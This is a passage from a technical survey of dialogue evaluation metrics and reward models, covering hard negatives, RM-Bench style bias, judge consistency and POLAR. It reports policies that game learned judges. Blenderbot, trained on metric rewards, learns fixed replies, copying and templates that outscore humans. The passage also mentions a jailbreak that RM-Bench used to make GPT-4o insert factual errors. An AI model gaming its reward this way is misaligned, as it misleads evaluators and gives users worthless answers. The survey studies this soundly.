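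Training on Reddit with more random replies raised accuracy against random replies from 72.65% to 84.16%, but accuracy against hard negatives rose only from 58.10% to 59.82%. By contrast, when Sai and colleagues added 1% of the hard negatives (500 replies) to the fine-tuning data, DEB's accuracy on hard negatives alone rose from 45.6% to 70.85%.

Hard negatives can't simply replace random ones in training, though. BERT+DNN fell to 60.49% against random replies when trained only on hard negatives. A judge whose bad examples all share words with the context may learn to treat shared words as a sign of a bad reply, and so accept random replies, which have none. DEB lost little, perhaps because its Reddit training already included many random replies.

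The 92.65% also needs some caution because the same annotators wrote the hard negatives for training and for testing. A judge could learn their habits as well as how to tell relevant replies from irrelevant ones. For example, it could use length, since the hard negatives averaged 13.8 words and the relevant replies 10.1.

Human ratings of chatbot replies are a better test of whether hard negatives help. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) found a smaller benefit on these ratings in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*. They argue that judges trained against random replies learn to reward replies that share content with the context. Real chatbots nearly always stay on topic, so their mistakes are more often contradictions, wrong times or answers from the wrong speaker's point of view.

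To make hard negatives for a conversation, Gupta and colleagues had a model generate replies from that conversation's keywords and the context of a different conversation. On 1,500 rated replies, mostly from chatbots, a judge trained against random replies had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the ratings. Adding the annotators' hard negatives to the training data raised it to 0.37, and adding the generated ones instead raised it to 0.40.

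A cruder method, which altered real replies by swapping names and numbers or negating sentences, did not improve accuracy on the DailyDialog++ hard negatives. It still raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.39, probably because the errors it introduced resembled those that chatbots make. A judge can therefore improve on one set of hard negatives without improving at scoring real systems, and vice versa.

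### Metrics as rewards

A metric's correlation with human ratings is measured only on the kinds of reply that existing chatbots produce. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, searched for other replies that would score well. They trained Blenderbot, then a state-of-the-art chatbot, by reinforcement learning on three datasets, using each of six metric scores in turn as the reward. They ran each combination of score and dataset ten times and kept the run with the highest reward.

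In 13 of the 18 combinations, Blenderbot ended up giving the same reply to every conversation. In three it copied parts of the context, and in two it filled a template with words from the context. These crude tricks scored higher than human-written replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. The table shows the results on DailyDialog.

| Metric | Bad examples in training | Blenderbot's trick | Its score | Score of human replies |
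|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval part | Random replies | Copying | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| MAUDE | Semantic and syntactic negatives | Fixed reply | 0.985 | 0.898 |
| USR, language-model part | None | Fixed reply | 0.505 | 0.409 |
| Blender language model | None | Fixed reply | 0.239 | 0.183 |
| ATT | Mainly machine-written replies | Fixed reply | 0.435 | 0.0006 |
| USR, combined | As for its two parts | Template | 7.091 | 7.904 |

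For MAUDE, the fixed reply was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" Deriu and colleagues used MAUDE as released, trained on PersonaChat but not on DailyDialog. On PersonaChat, the fixed reply that Blenderbot learned scored 0.933, slightly below the 0.951 for human replies. Unfamiliar data can't explain all the failures, because Deriu and colleagues retrained USR on each dataset and Blenderbot still learned to exploit it.

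One would expect a reply that copies the conversation to fool a judge that learned relevance from random replies. A copy shares as much content with the conversation as any reply can, and the random replies never include one.

More surprisingly, a single fixed reply about loving music averaged 0.977 on PersonaChat under the retrieval part of USR, while people's replies averaged 0.927. An ideal classifier trained on one random reply for each real one could not give a fixed reply an average score above 0.5, because no reply can be more likely than usual in every conversation. Blenderbot had therefore found text that the classifier scored wrongly, which is a different fault from learning relevance instead of quality.

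The experiment doesn't show that random negatives make a metric exploitable, because several of the metrics used few or none. ATT is the clearest case. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, trained it to tell human replies from machine-written ones. In repeated rounds, a generator learned to fool ATT, and ATT then trained on the generator's replies from every round so far. ATT was the only metric that copying did not fool, but on PersonaChat it gave 0.813 to a string of swear words and punctuation and 0.002 to human replies.

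Any fixed judge may be open to this sort of attack. Chi and colleagues found this in a frozen distillation judge, and it was later found in language-model judges used as rewards. The bad examples a judge is trained on seem to affect which trick works more than whether any trick works. Deriu and colleagues were looking for the worst case, so we can't infer from their results how often a chatbot trained in some other way would score well for a bad reply.

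Some of MAUDE's errors appeared without such a search. On DailyDialog, it gave a deliberately undertrained chatbot a score of 0.891, almost the same as the 0.898 it gave people. Human raters gave the chatbot 0.73 out of 2 and people 1.78.

### Agreement with human ratings

Several of these metrics still agreed with human ratings, including in tests their developers did not run. In the data of Deriu and colleagues, the retrieval part of USR had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.61 with the ratings, depending on the dataset. Copying fooled the same metric, but none of the rated chatbots had learned to copy.

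*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) is the largest independent test, covering 23 metrics and 10 datasets, though two of its three authors had developed USR. Yeh et al. note that replies from systems of very different quality are easier to tell apart, since the worst ones contain simple mistakes. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings of single replies on four of the datasets. Asterisks mark correlations that are not statistically significant.

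| Dataset | Source of the replies | Average context | USR | DEB | MAUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictiveEngage-DailyDialog | Simple recurrent network, and people | 12 words | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.06* |
| HolisticEval-DailyDialog | Simple recurrent network | 14 words | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| USR-TopicalChat | Small Transformer | 236 words | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.08* |
| FED | Meena and Mitsuku, two leading chatbots | 87 words | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.09* |

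USR and DEB agreed well with the ratings on the first two datasets, where the chatbots were weak, and poorly on FED, where they were strong. Yeh and colleagues point out that FED also has longer conversations, which many of these metrics handle badly. Length can't be the whole explanation, because DEB's correlation changed little with context length in their separate analysis, yet it was much lower on FED. USR's correlation was still 0.42 on the dataset with the longest conversations in the table, although USR had trained on the same collection of dialogues. DEB's correlation on that dataset was only 0.12, so weak chatbots didn't guarantee agreement either.

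The conference version of *RUBER* reports that the metric transfers fairly well between datasets. Yeh and colleagues retrained the metric on DailyDialog and found rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.19 on two datasets of replies from simple models. On three datasets with replies from better models, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. One of those three came from DailyDialog, so a change of subject matter can't explain the result there.

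Any judge would show some of this decline, since replies of similar quality are harder to tell apart. But the FED replies still had differences a metric could detect. DynaEval, which models how the turns of a conversation fit together, reached 0.32 on them. The rest of the decline probably occurred because these differences were no longer mainly about relevance, the property metrics learn best from random negatives.

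Averaging over many replies removes some of the noise, and these metrics often ranked whole systems well. USR ranked the systems in the same order as people did on both datasets that Mehri and Eskenazi collected. However, one dataset had only five systems and the other had four, and one of the "systems" in each was a person. Raters gave that person's replies 4.8 out of 5 on average, while no chatbot scored above 3.5. Mehri and Eskenazi advised developers to use USR alongside human evaluation for tuning a model, and not as evidence that one method outperforms another.

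## Reward models trained and tested on strong-versus-weak pairs

A judge learns little from random replies once chatbots stay on topic, so developers of reward models usually take their bad examples from working language models. A common method is to pair a strong model's output with a weaker model's and label the strong model's as better. Nobody has to read the outputs to label them, and the label is usually right. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired outputs from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o's judgments matched the label in 80.5% of the pairs.

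So a reward model could match GPT-4o on 80.5% of these pairs by recognising which model wrote each output, without checking any facts. Length, layout and stock phrases can all indicate the source. Test pairs built the same way wouldn't expose the problem, as with the judge that learned fluency from random text.

Reward models respond weakly to the styles of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more probable an output was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the scores from five reward models. Across ten language models, the correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, or 1% of the variation in how the outputs ranked. For some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. Some of this correlation may be justified, since text typical of a good model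 also tends to be good.

### RM-Bench

Benchmarks for reward models can have the same flaw as the training data. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two outputs a higher score in chat, safety and reasoning. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argues that benchmarks of this kind often take the better output from a stronger model to save money, so a reward model can do well by favouring that model's style.

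Their own benchmark takes the right and wrong outputs from the same model, GPT-4o. For chat, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each problem, checked them against known solutions and automatic tests, and kept one right and one wrong. Safety is a partial exception, because an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies that a judge should reject.

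GPT-4o's original outputs were long and used Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Three versions of the right output and three of the wrong one give nine pairings, and a reward model's accuracy on each pairing fills one cell of a 3×3 matrix. Each cell belongs to one of three splits:

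| | Wrong output: concise | Wrong output: detailed | Wrong output: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right output: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right output: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right output: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The score for each split is the average of its three cells. On the easy split, the right output has the more elaborate style. On the normal split the styles match, and on the hard split the wrong output has the more elaborate style. In chat, for example, the concise right answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the formatted wrong ones average 489.

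In one of the benchmark's examples, about Schrödinger's cat, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means a 50.2% chance of preferring the correct sentence. A longer version of the false sentence scored higher than both, at 4.66.

### The hard split in 2024 and 2026

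A judge that guesses gets 50% on every split. The table shows some results from 2024, followed by results from 2026.

| Reward model | Tested | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard design | 2026 | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% |
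| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge design | 2026 | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge design | 2026 | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard training | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 2026 | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024 but scored below 50% on the hard split. It was right on only 28.4% of hard maths pairs and 30.7% of hard code pairs. Of the top 20 models that year, 13 scored below 50% on the hard split. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score well below 50% means that style is pushing the verdict towards the wrong answer.

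Small reward models trained in 2026 on ordinary preference data have much the same weakness. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model condenses its internal representation of a text into one score. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the hard split from 34.8% to 43.0%. With the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, the overall average rose from 58.0% to 59.8% but accuracy on the hard split fell from 34.7% to 21.1%, so an improved average can hide a stronger style bias.

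Better reward models are available. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series was trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes them as state of the art at resisting length and formatting on RM-Bench. But Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, including some from this series, make the opposite mistake and penalise length. When a language model padded correct answers to school maths problems from about 170 words to 480, these reward models more often preferred a wrong answer of about 180 words.

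A high score on the hard split can therefore come from a bias against elaborate style. SOLAR has the highest hard score in the table, but it scores 12 points lower on the easy split. A judge that ignored style would get about the same score on all three splits, so the gap between easy and hard is a better measure of style bias than the hard score alone.

Liu and colleagues also tested scores from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's score is the log ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. After training on four preference datasets, these scores were right 57.5% to 62.1% of the time on RM-Bench, against 52.2% to 60.1% for ordinary reward models trained on the same data. When the researchers used only the trained policy's probabilities, accuracy fell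 to between 44.6% and 54.4%. Dividing by the starting model's probability may help because it cancels much of what made a text likely before preference training, including its fluency.

RM-Bench scores may predict how well a policy performs after a reward model is used to train it. In tests with four reward models, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained policies' performance on other tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The 0.55 correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so it is encouraging but not conclusive.

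### Chance when the judge must be right twice

The 50% chance level assumes one verdict per pair. To guard against position bias, evaluators often run each pair in both orders and count the pair as correct only if the judge is right both times. A judge that guesses independently each time gets 25% of the pairs right (0.5 × 0.5), and one that always picks the first output gets 0%. Order can't affect a reward model, so its chance level stays at 50%.

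*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the stricter scoring on JudgeBench, where each pair has a right and a wrong answer from the same strong model. Prometheus-2-7B, an early judge model, scored 24.9%, about what guessing would give under this scoring. GPT-4o scored 50.3%, about twice the chance level. Reasoning models did far better, with OpenAI's o1 scoring 83.7%.

Xu and colleagues found that judges changed their verdicts after the two outputs were swapped much more often on these reasoning tasks than on chat, long-form answers or summaries, and concluded that the judges were often guessing. A calculation supports this. Suppose a judge always picks the better output on a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses independently in each order on the rest. It will be right in both orders on $k + (1-k)/4$ of the pairs, and choose the same output both times on $k + (1-k)/2$. CompassJudger-7B was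 right in both orders on 49.1% of pairs, which gives $k = 32\%$ and a predicted consistency of 66%, compared with a measured 68.9%.

Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B further to make it more consistent, using reinforcement learning on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers. For each pair, the model wrote 16 judgments with the answers in each order, and the training compared the judgments' rewards both within each order and across the two. The resulting judge, J4R, was right in both orders on 56.9% of pairs and consistent on 81.1%.

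Most of that gain comes from the judge giving the same answer in both orders more often. When its answer changes with the order, it is right in exactly one of the two, so its average accuracy on a single order is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share on which its answer changes. That accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 66.3%, and the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from about 20% to 24%.

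### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues tried to remove style bias by changing how much each training pair counts. They first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 preference pairs. Then they sampled many slightly altered versions of its parameters and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split. If the versions with a lower loss on some training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The measure of this effect is the pair's susceptibility,

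$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on an RM-Bench split, $\ell_j$ the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the loss on that split.

The researchers then aimed for a higher loss on the easy split and a lower loss on the other two. They used the susceptibilities to calculate the smallest set of changes to the pairs' weights that should produce this, and retrained the model with the new weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected outputs in those pairs.

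Accuracy on the hard split rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. In chat, easy accuracy fell from 90.5% and hard accuracy rose from 29.9%, both to about 66%. But accuracy on the normal split, where style can't help or hurt, fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. So the judge gave less weight to style without getting better at judging content. In code, hard accuracy stayed at about 29%.

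The new weights also made the judge favor refusals too often. On harmless requests that sound alarming, easy accuracy fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer is preferred to a refusal at most half its length. The method had sharply reduced the weight of these pairs, probably in part because they seem to reward length. Restoring their normal weight shrank the drop to 13 points without reducing the gain on the hard split.

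The 14-point gain partly reflects fitting to the test, because RM-Bench was used both to set the weights and to measure the result. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The weights still seem to capture something about the data itself. Without recalculation, they raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model.

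### Rewarding the right reasons

A judge that writes out its reasoning can be trained on the reasons as well as the verdict. In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge lists the differences between two outputs and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to each output, and picks a winner.

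To produce training examples, a larger model wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the outputs, so that it couldn't invent criteria to suit a winner it already favoured. The judge was then trained by reinforcement learning. A wrong verdict received a reward of 0, and a right verdict received a score for how well the judge's differences and criteria matched a reference list, so a right verdict for unrelated reasons received no reward.

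Chen and colleagues compared this with rewarding the verdict alone, starting from the same Qwen3-8B judge. A "spurious" verdict here is a correct one whose reasons don't match the reference list.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

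Rewarding only the verdict raised the RewardBench score but lowered the RM-Bench score, so a developer who checked only RewardBench would have thought the training had worked. The two benchmarks also rank other models differently. On ordinary chat pairs, InternLM2-7B-Reward is right 99.2% of the time on RewardBench and 61.7% on RM-Bench, while RightDiff is right 89.4% of the time on RewardBench and 73.1% on RM-Bench.

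The 76.1% covers all three splits, so it isn't comparable with the hard-split figures above. It beats GPT-4o's 72.5%, but the proprietary judges in the comparison date from 2024. Another language model wrote the "right" reasons, which were kept only when its verdict matched the recorded preference. The judge has therefore learned to give that model's reasons, which may not always be the ones people had.

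### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues offer evidence for strong-versus-weak pairs, even when the "strong" model is itself weak. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer a small model's outputs over those of an even smaller one. They compared this with training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had rated outputs from much larger models. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction-following, and average resistance to jailbreaks on three others.

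| Preference data | Preferred model's own average | Average after training | Jailbreak resistance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 79.1 |

The best weak pairs matched the official data, and the student improved even with outputs from a model 11 points worse than itself. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the model to copy the preferred outputs of weaker models cut its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

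Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a student and two teachers are linear classifiers. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the true ones. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse one's moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. That difference points partly towards the truth whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, however poor both teachers are. A small step improves the student if

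$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle,$$

where each $e$ is the part of a classifier's parameters at right angles to the truth, in other words its errors. The right-hand side is large when the better teacher's distinctive errors resemble the student's own.

If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%, the left-hand side is 0.096. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, the step stops helping once the cosine between $e_0$ and $e_c-e_r$ exceeds about 0.16. Random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so random errors do little harm. Geng and colleagues prove that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. But stylistic habits can cause errors that aren't random. If the better teacher writes longer answers and the student already overvalues length, their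 errors line up, and the guarantee may not hold.

Another of their experiments shows how strongly a model can learn a stylistic difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1. Training exaggerated the difference in headings far beyond anything in the data, and it would presumably do the same with any other consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers.

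Length alone doesn't explain the benchmark gains, because the preferred outputs were shorter on average in all three weak datasets. Training on the best of them raised the student's score on a competition maths test from 31.2 to 42.6, which a change of style could hardly explain. That dataset also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because the 3B Qwen model, which produced the preferred outputs, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, which produced the rejected ones. That can't be the full explanation, because resistance also fell with the Llama pairs, where the preferred outputs came from the more resistant model. The prompts, which all four datasets share, may be partly responsible.

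A larger quality gap between the paired models generally helped the student more, until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale and the gains levelled off. But training the student to prefer the outputs of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made it worse, possibly because this lowered the probability of outputs that were better than the student's own.

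All of this is consistent with RM-Bench. Geng and colleagues measured whether a policy improves on average, which only requires the contrast to point in roughly the right direction. RM-Bench measures whether a judge gets individual pairs right when style and correctness conflict, and a judge that has learned both can still choose the wrong output. Wang and colleagues found both effects in a single set of training pairs, where an instruction-tuned model wrote the preferred outputs and a base model without that tuning wrote the rejected ones. They estimated that these pairs mostly improved the reward model's results on RM-Bench but tended to help most on the easy split, so the reweighting gave them less influence.

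## POLAR and judges that score closeness to a reference

Reward models trained on strong-versus-weak pairs can learn to recognise which model wrote an output, which their developers treat as a fault. POLAR (policy discriminative learning) is deliberately trained to do something similar. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University trained it to judge whether two outputs came from the same policy. During reinforcement learning, POLAR compares an output from the policy in training with a good reference answer, and gives a higher reward the more the output looks like the work of whatever produced the reference.

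### From reward to density ratio

The argument for POLAR starts from the usual objective in reinforcement learning for language models. A policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward $r$ without moving too far from the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, so for each prompt $x$ it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Define a new policy by

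$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

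The reward is a log density ratio between the optimal and initial policies, plus a constant for each prompt. An output that becomes ten times as likely under the optimal policy has a reward $2.3\beta$ above one whose probability stays the same.

Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model measures the difference between policies, and that developers can train it to do so. The first claim follows from the algebra, but the second needs further support. The identity holds for every reward, including a bad one, so it can't show that closeness to some target is worth rewarding. POLAR also scores how alike two outputs look, which is different from computing this ratio. The derivation is better read as a motivation for the training method than as a proof that it works.

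### Pre-training on policy identity

For pre-training, Dou and colleagues took the openings of ordinary texts and drew two policies at random from a pool of 184 language models and training checkpoints. The first policy wrote two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the second wrote one, $b$. With $a_1$ as the reference, POLAR learns to score $a_2$ above $b$ by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big).$$

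This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reference as an extra input. The general density-ratio result implies that the ideal score is the log of the candidate's likelihood under the policy that wrote the reference, relative to its likelihood under the other policies in the pool. POLAR has to infer that policy from the reference text alone.

The labels were free, so the researchers could train on 3.6 trillion tokens. About 99% of these came from continuations generated by base models without instruction tuning. Pre-training the seven-billion-parameter version took 175 hours on 912 GPUs.

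This stage gives POLAR no information about which policy is better. If a very small model wrote the reference, another output from that model should score above one from a far stronger model. A right answer and a wrong answer from the same model also count as a matching pair, so a difference in correctness is noise unless it helps identify the source.

### What human ranking adds

Fine-tuning adds the missing human preferences. People ranked three outputs for each of about 150,000 prompts. The best became the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst. Fine-tuning took half an hour on 16 processors.

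Dou and colleagues say in their description of the method that all three outputs come from one policy, which would prevent an output's source from indicating its quality. But they also report that, for prompts from existing preference datasets, they kept the two existing outputs and added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. For real user queries, they generated outputs with models from the pool or with these stronger ones. POLAR could therefore still use the source as a clue to the ranking.

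The preference test has the same layout as the fine-tuning data. POLAR receives the top-ranked output as a reference and must choose between the second and third. The questions came mainly from RMB, a benchmark with several ranked outputs for each of 3,162 questions. On STEM questions, POLAR-7B was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best of five older reward models. On creative writing, it was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the best older model.

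These two gains are the largest in the test. The published percentages suggest that it had about 84 STEM questions and 76 creative-writing questions. That is enough to rule out chance for gaps this wide, but each percentage is still uncertain by about eight points. Over all categories, POLAR-7B averaged 76.3%, compared with 72.4% for Skywork-Reward-27B, which saw no reference.

Much of POLAR's gain on STEM and creative writing comes from having the best answer to compare with. Dou and colleagues also tried an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, and chose the candidate whose vector was closer to the reference's. This method scored 72.9% on STEM and 78.1% on creative writing, closing about 70% of the gap between the older reward models and POLAR-7B. It scored only 47.1% on coding, however, and averaged only 65.5% overall. The older reward models couldn't make good use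 of the reference, and their average accuracy fell when the researchers added it to the prompt.

The researchers also removed parts of POLAR's training. The reinforcement-learning columns below give InternLM3-8B-Instruct's average score on 20 benchmarks, which was 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | After reinforcement learning, 1.8B | After reinforcement learning, 7B |
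|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Without human ranking | 66.3% | – | – | – |
| Without pre-training | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Without pre-training or reference | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |

Trained only on policy identity, POLAR-1.8B reaches 66.3% preference accuracy, and training on human rankings adds nearly eight points. At seven billion parameters, pre-training makes no difference to preference accuracy, while including a reference adds 5.7 points. In reinforcement learning, pre-training helps more than the reference, adding 2.4 points compared with 1.0.

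A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning produces outputs unlike any in the ranked triples, while POLAR's pre-training covered a far wider range of text. POLAR stays fixed during reinforcement learning, and Chi and colleagues found that a policy can learn to exploit a frozen judge. The method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) retrains the judge as the policy changes. POLAR's training on 184 policies may partly make up for the lack of retraining, since Chi and colleagues' judge had learned from a single teacher and student.

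### Reinforcement learning with a reference answer

POLAR-7B improved all four policies that Dou and colleagues trained with it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 47.4 to 56.3, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's rose from 64.5 to 70.5. With WorldPM, an older reward model ten times POLAR's size, the same two policies reached 49.6 and 67.2.

POLAR had an advantage in this comparison because its reference answers, which came from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, gave it extra information about what a good answer looks like. The older reward models worked better without those answers, and the researchers reported those models' results without them. Access to good answers can't fully explain POLAR's results, though, because training policies to copy the same references barely helped. InternLM3 scored 56.4 after copying them and 63.2 after reinforcement learning with POLAR-7B.

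About 60% of Llama's gain came from the five benchmarks on which a language model judges general chat answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, for instance, rose from 23.7% to 72.3%. Its score rose from 51.8 to 56.0 on a set of competition maths problems and fell from 60.7 to 50.7 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Some of the chat gain may come from Llama sounding more like the models that wrote the references.

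### An answer better than the reference

Suppose quality is a single number and the reference scores 8. A judge that scores closeness to the reference correctly picks a candidate at 7 over one at 5, but it also wrongly picks the 7 over a candidate at 10, because 7 is closer to 8.

POLAR's fine-tuning and preference test contain only the first kind of choice, because the reference is always the top-ranked output. The reinforcement-learning experiments also contain mostly this kind, since stronger models wrote the references. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens once a policy can do better than its reference.

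In the first of two worked examples from Dou and colleagues, the prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is one short sentence with the correct count, three. POLAR-7B gave an exact copy of the reference 0.69 and a reworded version −1.34. An answer that spelled out the word and correctly counted three got −6.48, and a plain wrong answer got −9.52. All the right answers scored above the wrong one, but the one that showed its working was 7.2 points below the exact copy and only 3.0 points above the wrong answer.

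The second prompt is a request for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A copy of the reference scored 0.47. A different summary that the researchers considered witty and accurate scored −6.92, only 0.8 above a near-copy of the reference that replaced the sandworms and spice with wizards and magic. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, POLAR would rank the different summary above the false near-copy 69% of the time, and the exact copy above the different summary more than 99.9% of the time. These are only two examples, which the developers chose to show POLAR working well, but they show that a policy could gain far more reward by moving towards the reference's wording than by correcting a factual error.

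Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, used POLAR-7B on a task where the reference is less clearly the best answer. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to review scientific papers, using a human review as the reference. They chose POLAR because open-ended criticism has no single correct answer, so closeness to expert reviews seemed a natural standard. The table shows POLAR's scores beside ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, and a format score for including the required headings and staying between 2,000 and 10,000 characters.

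| Model | POLAR | ROUGE-1 | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.26 | 0.228 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 0.234 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | −2.36 | 0.341 | 1.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 0.329 | 1.46 |
| InternReviewer | −0.91 | 0.354 | 1.50 |

Su and colleagues distrust the shared-word scores because those scores rank the untrained Qwen model level with or above much stronger models. Yet POLAR also ranks Qwen above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A review with every heading but the wrong length gets a format score of 0.5, so most reviews from those two models probably broke the length limits. Their low POLAR scores may reflect length and layout more than the quality of the criticism. InternReviewer's POLAR score is weak evidence of quality because POLAR was part of its reward.

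A reference can guide a policy without being its target. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe pictures. It uses the reference caption only as a partial list of facts, because a reward for imitation is highest at the reference itself. A judge looks for facts that the new caption omits or contradicts, then checks each one against the picture. If the picture and the reference disagree, the judge goes by the picture.

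In their simplified model, a picture contains $N$ facts, the reference mentions a random $m$ of them, and the caption gets $c$ right. The chance that the caption covers the whole reference is

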